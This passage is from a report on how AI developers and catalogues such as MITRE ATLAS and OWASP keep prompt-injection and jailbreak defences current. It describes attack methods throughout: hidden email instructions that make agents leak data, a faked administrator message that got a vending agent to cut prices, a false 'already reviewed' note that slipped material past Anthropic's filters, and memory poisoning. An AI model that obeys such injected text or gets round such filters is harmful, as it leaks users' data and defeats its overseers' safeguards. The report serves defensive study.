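OpenAI says its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not come up in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. One new class of attack prompted the December update. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users.

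OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model. Engineers can use records of successful attacks to find gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each task, then fix them without retraining the model. If criminals attack Atlas, the company can imitate their techniques and run those attacks through the same process.

### Missing figures, and some later ones

The December post doesn't define the new class of attack, or give the repair time or any attack success rate from before or after the update. Dataconomy reports that the updated agent identified the injected email in the resignation example, but this amounts to passing one regression test.

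OpenAI tells users that the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an email, but the post doesn't say whether the agent asked before it sent the resignation letter. Under Check 4 in the illustrative list for an email assistant, the mail server rejects any message without a matching approval. That check would have kept the letter in the drafts folder even though the malicious email had fooled the model.

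OpenAI published more numbers in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red, its strongest automated attacker so far. It had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results below, from OpenAI's announcement and accompanying paper, show what this kind of training can do for a GPT model, but they don't measure the December repair to Atlas.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Over 95% succeeded against GPT-5.1, under 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol |
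| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in scenarios kept out of training | Under 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
| Especially strong attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

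The 0.05% figure is the least informative of these for a product like Atlas. It covers only direct injections from the attacker that helped train the model. The perfect score against human attacks is also weak evidence, because OpenAI replayed old attacks instead of asking people to write new ones for GPT-5.6.

The fourth row is the most useful. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept several datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. OpenAI warns that errors and ambiguities in the tests sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%. Even so, the model was much less reliable on unfamiliar material than a buyer would expect from the 0.05% figure.

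OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The paper describes these as average success rates, so people as a group may have succeeded in more than 13% of the scenarios. It also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

GPT-Red attacked an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. By faking data that marked its message as coming from an administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, but the new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

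### Reports from outside

Outside researchers don't share the developer's assumptions about where an attack will come from. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that researchers reported in 2025, which closely resembles the ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but among the ordinary tasks it tells the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process.

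OpenAI concluded that the most effective attacks now resemble scams aimed at people, and that filters in front of an agent usually miss them. It therefore added a control called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This is a better response to the report than adding the email to a training set, because it can also stop a leak that begins with a different email.

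Google uses more sources to find new attacks on its Workspace products, such as Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists human red teams, automated attacks, public disclosures and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Google also invites researchers to live hacking events, where they can attack features before release. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know about it, record its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

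Google then uses software to generate variants of the attack, trains its detectors on some and keeps others for testing. Because retraining takes time, engineers can first change a central set of rules, for example to block a particular text pattern or require the user's confirmation. They measure a new defence by comparing attacks on Workspace with and without it. Gavish says the process has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

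Government testers can get access that bug bounty hunters would not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Staff from the two government bodies attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, before and after deployment. Anthropic gave them protected and unprotected versions of its models, details of the defences, and the classifiers' live scores.

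The testers found that they could get material past the filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also built a jailbreak that worked across many requests by encoding the harmful conversation. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack, which is the kind of repair the update cycle is meant to produce. Anthropic says bounties are better at producing many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle flaws that take technical knowledge of the system to spot.

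### Which reports count as vulnerabilities

Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security. This rule would cover the Atlas resignation letter but not a web page that only changes an assistant's tone. Companies then use severity scores to decide how urgent the repair is, although assessors can disagree about the scores, as Microsoft and NIST did over EchoLeak.

Rules like Microsoft's are sensible for a supplier with thousands of reports to sort, but they can exclude harms that matter to a customer. Suppose hidden text in a CV makes the recruiting assistant give the candidate a higher score. The text leaks no data and triggers no action beyond the scoring the recruiter asked for, so the model's supplier might close the report. But a manipulated score may be the hiring company's most important threat, so the company should keep its own entry for the attack, whatever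 the supplier decides.

A minor flaw can also become serious when combined with others. The gap in Copilot's link filter would have done little damage if the approved list of sites had been sound. A triage team that dismisses such a gap should still record it, so that someone can reopen the report when a related one arrives. If a bounty doesn't pay for minor flaws, outsiders have little reason to report them, so the supplier's catalogue may contain few.

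### Watching for attacks in live use

Reports depend on someone noticing an attack and choosing to tell the developer. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should expect attacks on their live products as a normal part of running them. They want teams to monitor AI products for signs of a break-in, as teams already do for office computers.

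For prompt injection, their proposed logs would include:

- **Retrieved documents.** The log identifies each document, its source and its age, and stores a short fingerprint of the text. Staff can then see whether someone has altered a document, or whether the same one keeps appearing before incidents.
- **Tool results.** Software checks that each result has the expected format. A paragraph of text in a field that should contain "true" or "false" is suspicious.
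- **Commands in data.** A classifier looks for instructions in material that should contain only information.

The last of these will probably be the least reliable, since a classifier with the same job missed the EchoLeak email. The format check is easier to trust because software can apply it without judging anyone's intentions, but it won't help with email, where any text is valid. Zhang and colleagues propose the scheme in a position paper, so it still needs testing to measure how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

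### Google's count of injections on the web

Developers can also look for attacks that people have left on public web pages. In an April 2026 study, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then people reviewed the results. Many of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

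The genuine injections included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a small number of injections that tried to steal data. Some told an agent to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of the malicious injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

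Google found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the November count, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the archive's size, which varies from month to month. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how common the attacks are.

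In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, the month before Google's baseline. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had written about 81% of the injections, often to control or identify visiting AI systems. In a larger collection that included two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. The most common was an instruction for the reader's AI to return random numbers.

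Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to see whether the injections worked. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Given this result, a developer could immediately check how its product prepares web pages for the model.

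Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would have missed an attack worded as naturally as the restructuring email. A web archive also doesn't include private inboxes, where attacks like EchoLeak arrive, and Google's scan left out most social media. The low counts are therefore a poor reason to delay a fix, but they suggest that in early 2026 few people were using the public web for the advanced attacks researchers had described.

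### Can fast repair replace robustness?

If every defence eventually fails, a company might do better to fix failures quickly than to spend years trying to build a model that resists everything. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this idea on jailbreaks in *Rapid Response* (November 2024). They used six known jailbreaking methods to attack three models, including GPT-4o, each behind a filter that checked the user's request.

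The researchers gave the defence as few as one successful example of each attack method. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers tried five ways of using them to update the defence. Retraining the filter worked best, cutting the success rate of the same methods by a factor of more than 240.

The reduction was still more than 15-fold against variants that the defence hadn't seen, such as a request hidden in Morse code when the examples used a Caesar cipher. Blocking text patterns worked well on familiar methods but lost much more of its effect on the variants. Google's pattern-blocking rules are therefore best used as a stopgap while engineers work on a broader fix.

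All five approaches made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the retrained filter. But they took the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which they acknowledge probably improved the results. The increase could be larger for a product with different users.

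The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and it didn't test indirect injection. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would design new ones to get around the updated filter. The study is still good evidence that one example can be enough to block close variants of an attack.

Newer work automates more of the repair. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system that revises an agent's defences without changing its model. HARD runs attacks on the agent and collects the failures. A language model classifies each failure by whether it came from what the agent was told or what it was allowed to do. Another call to a language model then rewrites the security policy in the agent's context or the rules that block its actions, and the cycle repeats.

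The table compares the agent with no added defence, the best of three handwritten defences, and the version of HARD that revises both parts.

| Attack | No added defence | Best handwritten defence | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed indirect injections | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| False entries planted in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Adaptive direct injections | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
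| Adaptive attacks spread over several requests | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

HARD did far better than the handwritten defences on fixed attacks, but its lead almost disappeared against the adaptive direct injections. Every rate in that row matches a whole number of scenarios out of 83, so the gap between 30.1% and 26.5% may be only three scenarios. Ruan and colleagues didn't run adaptive tests of indirect injection, the threat that matters most for an email assistant. Their text and table also give different figures for several fixed-attack rates. For planted memories, HARD's rate is 6.7% in one and 13.9% in the other, though either would be a large improvement.

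One experiment shows why a person should approve such revisions. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, the attack success rate for planted memories fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still completed 94.9% of tasks when there was no attack, so a release test that measured usefulness only without attacks would have missed this drop.

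Even a perfect repair comes too late for the first victims. If an injection works on 1% of recipients and the attacker sends 10,000 emails in an hour, about 100 people lose data before anyone is likely to have written a report. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they list timely detection as a condition of their approach. The full repair for EchoLeak took about four months from the first report.

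OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do, which should reduce the number of people harmed before a fix exists. The December update is an example, provided nobody outside the company had already found the same attack. This approach can't protect users from attacks that OpenAI's own testing misses. The only protection against those is a limit on what the agent can do, set before the attack happens.

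Repairs may also fit the developer's own attacker too closely. OpenAI's researchers saw a version of this problem while developing GPT-Red. An attacker trained against a single model often ended up using a narrow range of tricks, and a model trained only on those tricks would learn little else. Training against several models at once produced more varied attacks, and attacks that beat one model often failed on others. This broader training is a good partial remedy, but a company still needs outside testers to check the repair, since the scores on unfamiliar material ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

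Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, had a more basic criticism of the Atlas programme. He told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't settle what these systems are allowed to do or whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder calls that comparison misleading. The comparison is useful when it leads a company to limit an agent's powers as it would a new employee's, but it is a poor excuse for giving the agent access to everything and waiting for the next attack.

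Retraining can also improve a model's score while the threat model stays wrong. GPT-Red normally attacks by changing one tool result or a small set of files, because OpenAI's rules for the exercise give the attacker that much control. Those rules don't cover an attacker who splits an instruction between a web page and an email. A low attack success rate, though accurate for the test, would then be misleading about the product's security.

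Developers can avoid this by revising their assumptions along with the model, as OpenAI did with Safe Url and Anthropic did when it restructured its filters. OpenAI's December post mentions new safeguards for Atlas but no change to a threat model, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed one. The resignation letter would justify a threat model entry stating that anyone who can email the user may be able to send mail in the user's name. The release condition would be the approval rule in check 4, which testers would test by assuming that an attacker had already fooled the retrained model.

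## 2026: Keeping shared lists of attacks current

Most companies that build on a language model don't have staff and software looking for new attacks on their products, as OpenAI and Google do, so they learn about new attacks from public catalogues. Two of the best known are MITRE ATLAS, which began in 2020 as a matrix of attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which dates from 2023. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends assessing ATLAS as an aid to threat modelling. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

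To use a catalogue, a team matches each threat in its threat model to an entry and notes the catalogue's edition. When a new edition comes out, the team compares it with the previous one and decides which changes apply to its product. It should also record why the other changes don't apply, because those reasons may stop being true.

### What ATLAS contains

ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (the method), and divides some techniques into sub-techniques. It also includes mitigations (defences) and case studies of real attacks and demonstrations, broken down by technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, from September 2025. ATLAS had fewer than half as many techniques and case studies when its website opened in 2021.

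Version 5.0.0 added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents. MITRE developed the agent material with the security company Zenity. The new entries include changing an agent's configuration, discovering which tools it has, and using those tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A team that compared this version with the previous one by name alone would record the renamed technique as one deletion and one addition.

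The same version introduced a "technique maturity" field, which records the strongest evidence that a technique works:

- **Feasible**: it has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

With this field, MITRE might have listed prompt injection sooner. It could have listed the attack as feasible in September 2022 and changed the label as evidence arrived, without waiting for a case on a commercial product.

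The label does not measure how much damage a technique could do to a particular product. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, but it had no known victims, so on that evidence alone its method would count only as demonstrated. A release team can reasonably test realized techniques first, but it shouldn't skip a feasible one if its product has everything the attack needs.

### Working through one new technique

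One of the new sub-techniques is "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", in which an attacker plants content in an agent's memory. Suppose the company with the recruiting assistant has recently given it a memory, so that it can learn what each recruiter looks for. The table shows how the team might respond to this sub-technique and three other additions.

| Addition to ATLAS | Does it apply? | Response |
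|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Yes, the assistant keeps notes between sessions | Add a threat, a defence and a test |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Only if the assistant can change its own settings | Check, and remove the permission if it exists |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Only if the documents it searches contain passwords or keys | Search the documents and record the result |
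| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Not yet, because no tool can send data out | Reopen if the assistant gains permission to email candidates |

The team's existing test compares each candidate's score with and without hidden instructions. But a CV could contain an instruction for the assistant to remember that graduates of a certain college deserve top marks. That candidate's own score might look normal, so the test would pass, but all graduates of the college who applied the next month would receive inflated scores.

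The team therefore needs a test that runs across two sessions. Testers have the assistant read the hostile CV, then start a new session and have it score a set of clean CVs. They compare its scores with those from a copy that never saw the hostile CV. As a defence, the developers could stop the assistant from saving anything from a candidate's file, and record the source of every memory so that staff can find and delete a bad one.

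OWASP's 2026 list instead includes injections that persist in memory under Prompt Injection. The team's threat model entry should cite both catalogues and their editions, so that someone revisits the entry when either catalogue changes.

### Monthly releases

MITRE's update page for ATLAS lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months. The longest gap was the seven months from March to October 2024. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases.

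The change came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter say the project helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also added a filter to the website so users can sort techniques by maturity.

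The project has also begun to turn catalogue entries into tests. Its first scenarios use prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and the code lets the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code publicly. This could help a small team that understands a threat but doesn't know how to test for it. However, published attacks soon become known attacks, so testing for them has the same limits as regression testing.

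Monthly releases give teams more to read. If a team launches a major version of its product every quarter, someone could skim each month's changes for anything urgent and do the full comparison before the launch. The team should also check ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, because MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK's October edition added techniques focused on AI. That edition also restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11, nine versions earlier. Since withdrawn entries can return, a team should archive its decisions about them instead of deleting them.

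### The OpenClaw investigation

Even a monthly catalogue can be too slow when attackers are already exploiting a popular product. Cunningham and Dotter say Secure AI helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new incidents and advising on defence more quickly. The report appears to be the investigation MITRE announced on 9 February 2026 of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

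Sundar (2026) outlines the method in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The investigators matched the behaviour in a set of OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques, and drew the attack flow, a diagram of how one step leads to the next. They then worked out which techniques were "chokepoints" that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint is efficient because it can interrupt several attacks at once.

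Sundar's announcement doesn't name the chokepoints. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS*, an anonymous reference page, reports that the investigation identified seven new techniques. It also mentions a case study of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces. The page warns that some of its other ATLAS figures came from a vendor, so a team should check these details against MITRE's report before using them.

A company can apply the same method to published attacks on products like its own. The table shows this for two 2025 attacks, EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research. The mapping is a suggestion and does not come from MITRE.

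| Stage | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | Closest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Instructions in an email | Instructions in an email | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Collecting data | Copilot picks out private material in its context | The agent searches the user's Gmail | Data from AI Services |
| Getting data out | The display software loads a picture | The agent visits a web address | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, for ShadowLeak only |

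Both attacks needed the model to read an outsider's email in a session where it could also reach private data. Keeping outsiders' email and private data in separate sessions would have stopped both attacks, while blocking images would have stopped only EchoLeak. Willison and Meta reached the same conclusion in their design rules, but a team can reach it from the diagrams alone.

The title of Sundar's post calls the techniques the "likeliest", but a set of known incidents cannot establish that. It includes only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers can change their methods once defenders guard the chokepoint.

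### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP (2026) published its third Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents, dates the previous edition to 18 November 2024 and says OWASP based every earlier ranking only on a vote of practitioners.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that OWASP built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP's leaders wanted the data to be able to change an entry's rank, but they didn't want one year of noisy data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

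Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), and a risk ranked second on both measures would have beaten it with a score of 2. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. OWASP therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a large enough lead in the vote could outweigh a low incident count.

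| Risk, under its 2026 name | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | The system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
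| Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Requests overload the service or run up huge bills | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or other hidden text | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search that chooses documents for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
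| Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Respan, Invicti and SC Media agree on the order of OWASP's 2026 list, but ReversingLabs puts Misinformation sixth and Unbounded Consumption seventh. Invicti says Excessive Agency rose the most, but its own figures show that risk rising three places and Unbounded Consumption rising four. OWASP's own document is therefore the better source of ranks for anyone updating a checklist.

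A wrong rank matters because OWASP uses the rank as the identifier. In 2023, LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure. Respan points out that it meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption. A checklist line that says "LLM06: passed" could refer to any of three tests. Teams can avoid this ambiguity by writing the year after the identifier, as OWASP does.

Some changes also don't show in the headings, because OWASP added new attacks to existing entries instead of creating categories for them. Improper Output Handling now explicitly includes software that automatically fetches outside material mentioned in a model's answer, which is how the data left in EchoLeak. The same entry fell from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other entries had become more urgent, not because handling a model's output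 had become safe. A team that read only the headings, or covered only the top three risks, would miss the addition most relevant to an email assistant.

### Why so few injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it says, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

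But the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known attack on language models, and people tend to vote for what they remember. In the 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues, poisoning came first, perhaps because respondents remembered Tay. Searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues also found few serious injections on the public web, though they couldn't cover private inboxes.

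The number of records depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how often someone reports the attack. The invented numbers in the table show that both explanations can produce the same count.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Share reported | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, if defences hold it back | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Injection, if few attackers try it | 100 | 2% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
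| Another risk | 500 | 10% | 50 | 60% | 30 |

In the first row, the other risk looks 30 times as common as injection in the records but has only five times as many successes. The bias does not reverse the order, so the other risk is still doing more harm today, assuming that each success does equal damage. The case for ranking injection first depends on what would happen if teams relaxed their defences against it. If its success rate rose to 10%, the same 10,000 attempts would produce 1,000 successes. A company may therefore be better off using the vote to decide which defences it must keep and the incident count to decide where to add new ones.

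OWASP's explanation is plausible, but it conflicts with some of the evidence on defences. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, most in more than 90% of cases. If filters and training are holding back many skilled attackers, they are working much better in practice than in those tests. Limits on what agents can do may be preventing much of the harm, or few skilled attackers may be trying. Victims may also fail to notice attacks, as the EchoLeak email, for example, told Copilot not to mention it.

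The records are another problem. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so EchoLeak counts even though it has no known victims. It could also be classified by its cause (Prompt Injection), its result (Sensitive Information Disclosure) or the way the data got out (Improper Output Handling). If people tend to classify by result, some attacks that started with prompt injection will be counted under other entries.

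The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* counts real attacks, published flaws, research demonstrations and red team findings as incidents. It also includes an entry for each kind of test run by two testing tools. There is no sign that OWASP used this dataset, but anyone who ranks risks by counting entries needs to separate those that record harm to real victims from the rest.

OWASP is also less sceptical of the incident count for misinformation. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, and OWASP's leaders treat this as a sign that practitioners underestimate it. They may be right, since a wrong answer can now set off a wrong action. However, users can often see a wrong answer and complain about it, whereas a successful injection may leave no visible trace. If reporting bias lowers the count for injection, it could just as easily raise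 the count for misinformation.

Better data could settle much of the dispute. The most useful study would compare organisations that run similar agents and face similar attackers, but differ in how well they defend themselves. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended ones should suffer many more successful injections. If they suffer few as well, practitioners have probably overrated the threat. The organisations would have to share three things:

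- the number of attempts, including those that their defences blocked
- the success rate with the defences on, and in tests with them off
- the share of simulated attacks that staff noticed and reported, as an estimate of how many real ones go unrecorded

Until someone collects this data, the order of the list should have little effect on a release checklist. OWASP's main advice is to build the system so that fooling the model can't cause serious harm. This also limits the harm from misinformation. If only a recruiter can reject candidates, neither a hidden instruction nor the assistant's misreading of a CV can cause a rejection on its own.

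The dispute matters more for spending on injection detectors, which do nothing about honest mistakes. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can access. His company stands to gain from that advice, but the results from Nasr and colleagues support it.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking of Excessive Agency. He argues that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can pre-approve behaviour an agent has not yet generated. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, but quick detection doesn't protect the first person harmed. He is right that approving every action is impractical, but limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require anyone to predict what it will do.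 A login that can open only one candidate's file will not open the others, however the agent behaves.

### What full coverage leaves out

Catalogues will always lag behind attackers. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an injection that persisted in a model's memory. ATLAS had no entry for poisoning an agent's memory until September 2025, 31 months later, though users could have filed the attack under prompt injection before then. EchoLeak became public almost 14 months before OWASP released the 2026 list.

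Shorter bulletins can fill some of the gap. According to Claw Times, an anonymous news site, OWASP published a round-up on 14 April 2026 that matched eight incidents to its lists. It covered events up to 11 April, only three days earlier, but any later attack had to wait for another bulletin. A team should add a credible new attack to its own threat model straight away and fill in the catalogue reference later.

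A team can also check its product against the wrong list. OWASP now limits its Top 10 for LLM Applications to models that serve as a component of an application. Its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025, covers models that use tools and carry memory between sessions. An email assistant that drafts and sends replies fits both descriptions, so its developers need to read both lists.

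A product can cover every item on the right list and still be unsafe. Microsoft could have marked both Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling as covered because it had three controls in place, but EchoLeak got past them. Security teams often display their coverage as a heatmap, a grid that colours in each technique they can detect. A coloured square doesn't show how deep or effective that detection is, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a method for measuring both.

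Respan recommends naming the feature that exposes the product to each risk, such as memory for persistent injection. If a risk has no matching feature, either it doesn't apply or the team has forgotten part of the product. Some testers can't check every risk. Someone who can only chat with the recruiting assistant, for example, can try prompt injection but can't inspect where the model came from or who could alter its training data. The team should report the risks that testers couldn't check as untested, because someone summarising the results for the person approving the launch could easily mistake a blank for a pass.

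## 2026: Who must update the checks, and when

In February 2026 Yonatan Zunger, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, announced that the company was extending its Security Development Lifecycle to AI. Microsoft has used this process to tie threat models to launch decisions since 2004. It said it made the change partly because AI systems mix documents, tools and other agents in one place, which largely removes the clear trust boundaries of ordinary software. It also said that new models and tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle, which leaves less time for testing.

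The extended lifecycle has six pillars:

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Research | Studying new attacks, such as prompt injection and model poisoning |
| Policy | Rules for development and deployment, which staff revise after research findings and real incidents |
| Standards | Technical requirements and design patterns that put the policy into practice |
| Enablement | Tools, training and advice for the teams that build products |
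| Cross-functional collaboration | Work with people outside security, such as interface designers and business risk staff |
| Continuous improvement | Using feedback from real products to revise the policy, standards and training |

These pillars would suit almost any security programme. The new areas of guidance are more specific: threat modelling for AI, observability (recording enough to see what a system did and why), protecting memory, controlling agents' identities and permissions, publishing models, and shutting systems down safely. Microsoft promised practical guidance on all six. In the February post, it did not name any test that a product must pass or anyone who can stop a launch.

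### Guidance on threat models and logs

Microsoft's 2019 guidance gave reviewers a list of eleven threats. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to start with the assets instead, and to write down what the system should never do. For the recruiting assistant, a team might write that it should never send a candidate's CV outside the company. This is a better starting point than a list of attacks because the rule still applies when an attacker uses a method nobody has described yet.

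Teams should also model the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents. Microsoft wants them to trace how the software assembles the model's context, because mistaken assumptions about trust tend to build up there. They should include unintended harm, such as when a recruiter treats the assistant's score as an expert's judgement. Microsoft recommends reviewing all this often but sets no interval.

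After the February post, Microsoft published more detailed advice on observability. In its example, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes them to the email agent, which forwards sensitive documents to a stranger. Ordinary monitoring shows no errors because neither agent has crashed or slowed down. To find the cause, engineers need a record of what was in each agent's context, where it came from and whether the system treated it as trusted.

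Microsoft says this kind of logging "should be a release requirement", and that a system may not be ready if staff cannot reconstruct what an agent did. It also wants companies to write observability into their development standards instead of leaving it to individual teams. The requirement amounts to a release checklist item, much like the email assistant's check that staff can trace a leak.

### The argument over checklists

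That advice is somewhat at odds with the February post, in which Microsoft argued that security policy fails when teams treat it as a list to tick off. AI systems are flexible and unpredictable, so a requirement written for one product may make little sense for another. Microsoft prefers to give engineers examples of good work, explain how each defence reduces risk, and let them adapt the guidance while preserving the necessary security. *Complete AI threat modeling*, Microsoft's short page of advice for other organisations, likewise describes threat modelling as an ongoing way of thinking, not a one-time checklist.

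EchoLeak supports this view because Copilot already had the controls a reviewer would have ticked off on a checklist. Someone who understood why those controls existed might have asked whether an approved site could forward data elsewhere.

Two reviewers are more likely to reach the same result with a written test than with understanding alone, and an outsider can check their work later. A written condition also helps the person who wants to delay a launch. An engineer who says that an email agent seems risky is easy to overrule when the marketing campaign starts on Monday. But if the company agreed months earlier that the agent may not send email without approval, and a test shows it doing so, the manager who wants to launch has to explain why the rule should not apply.

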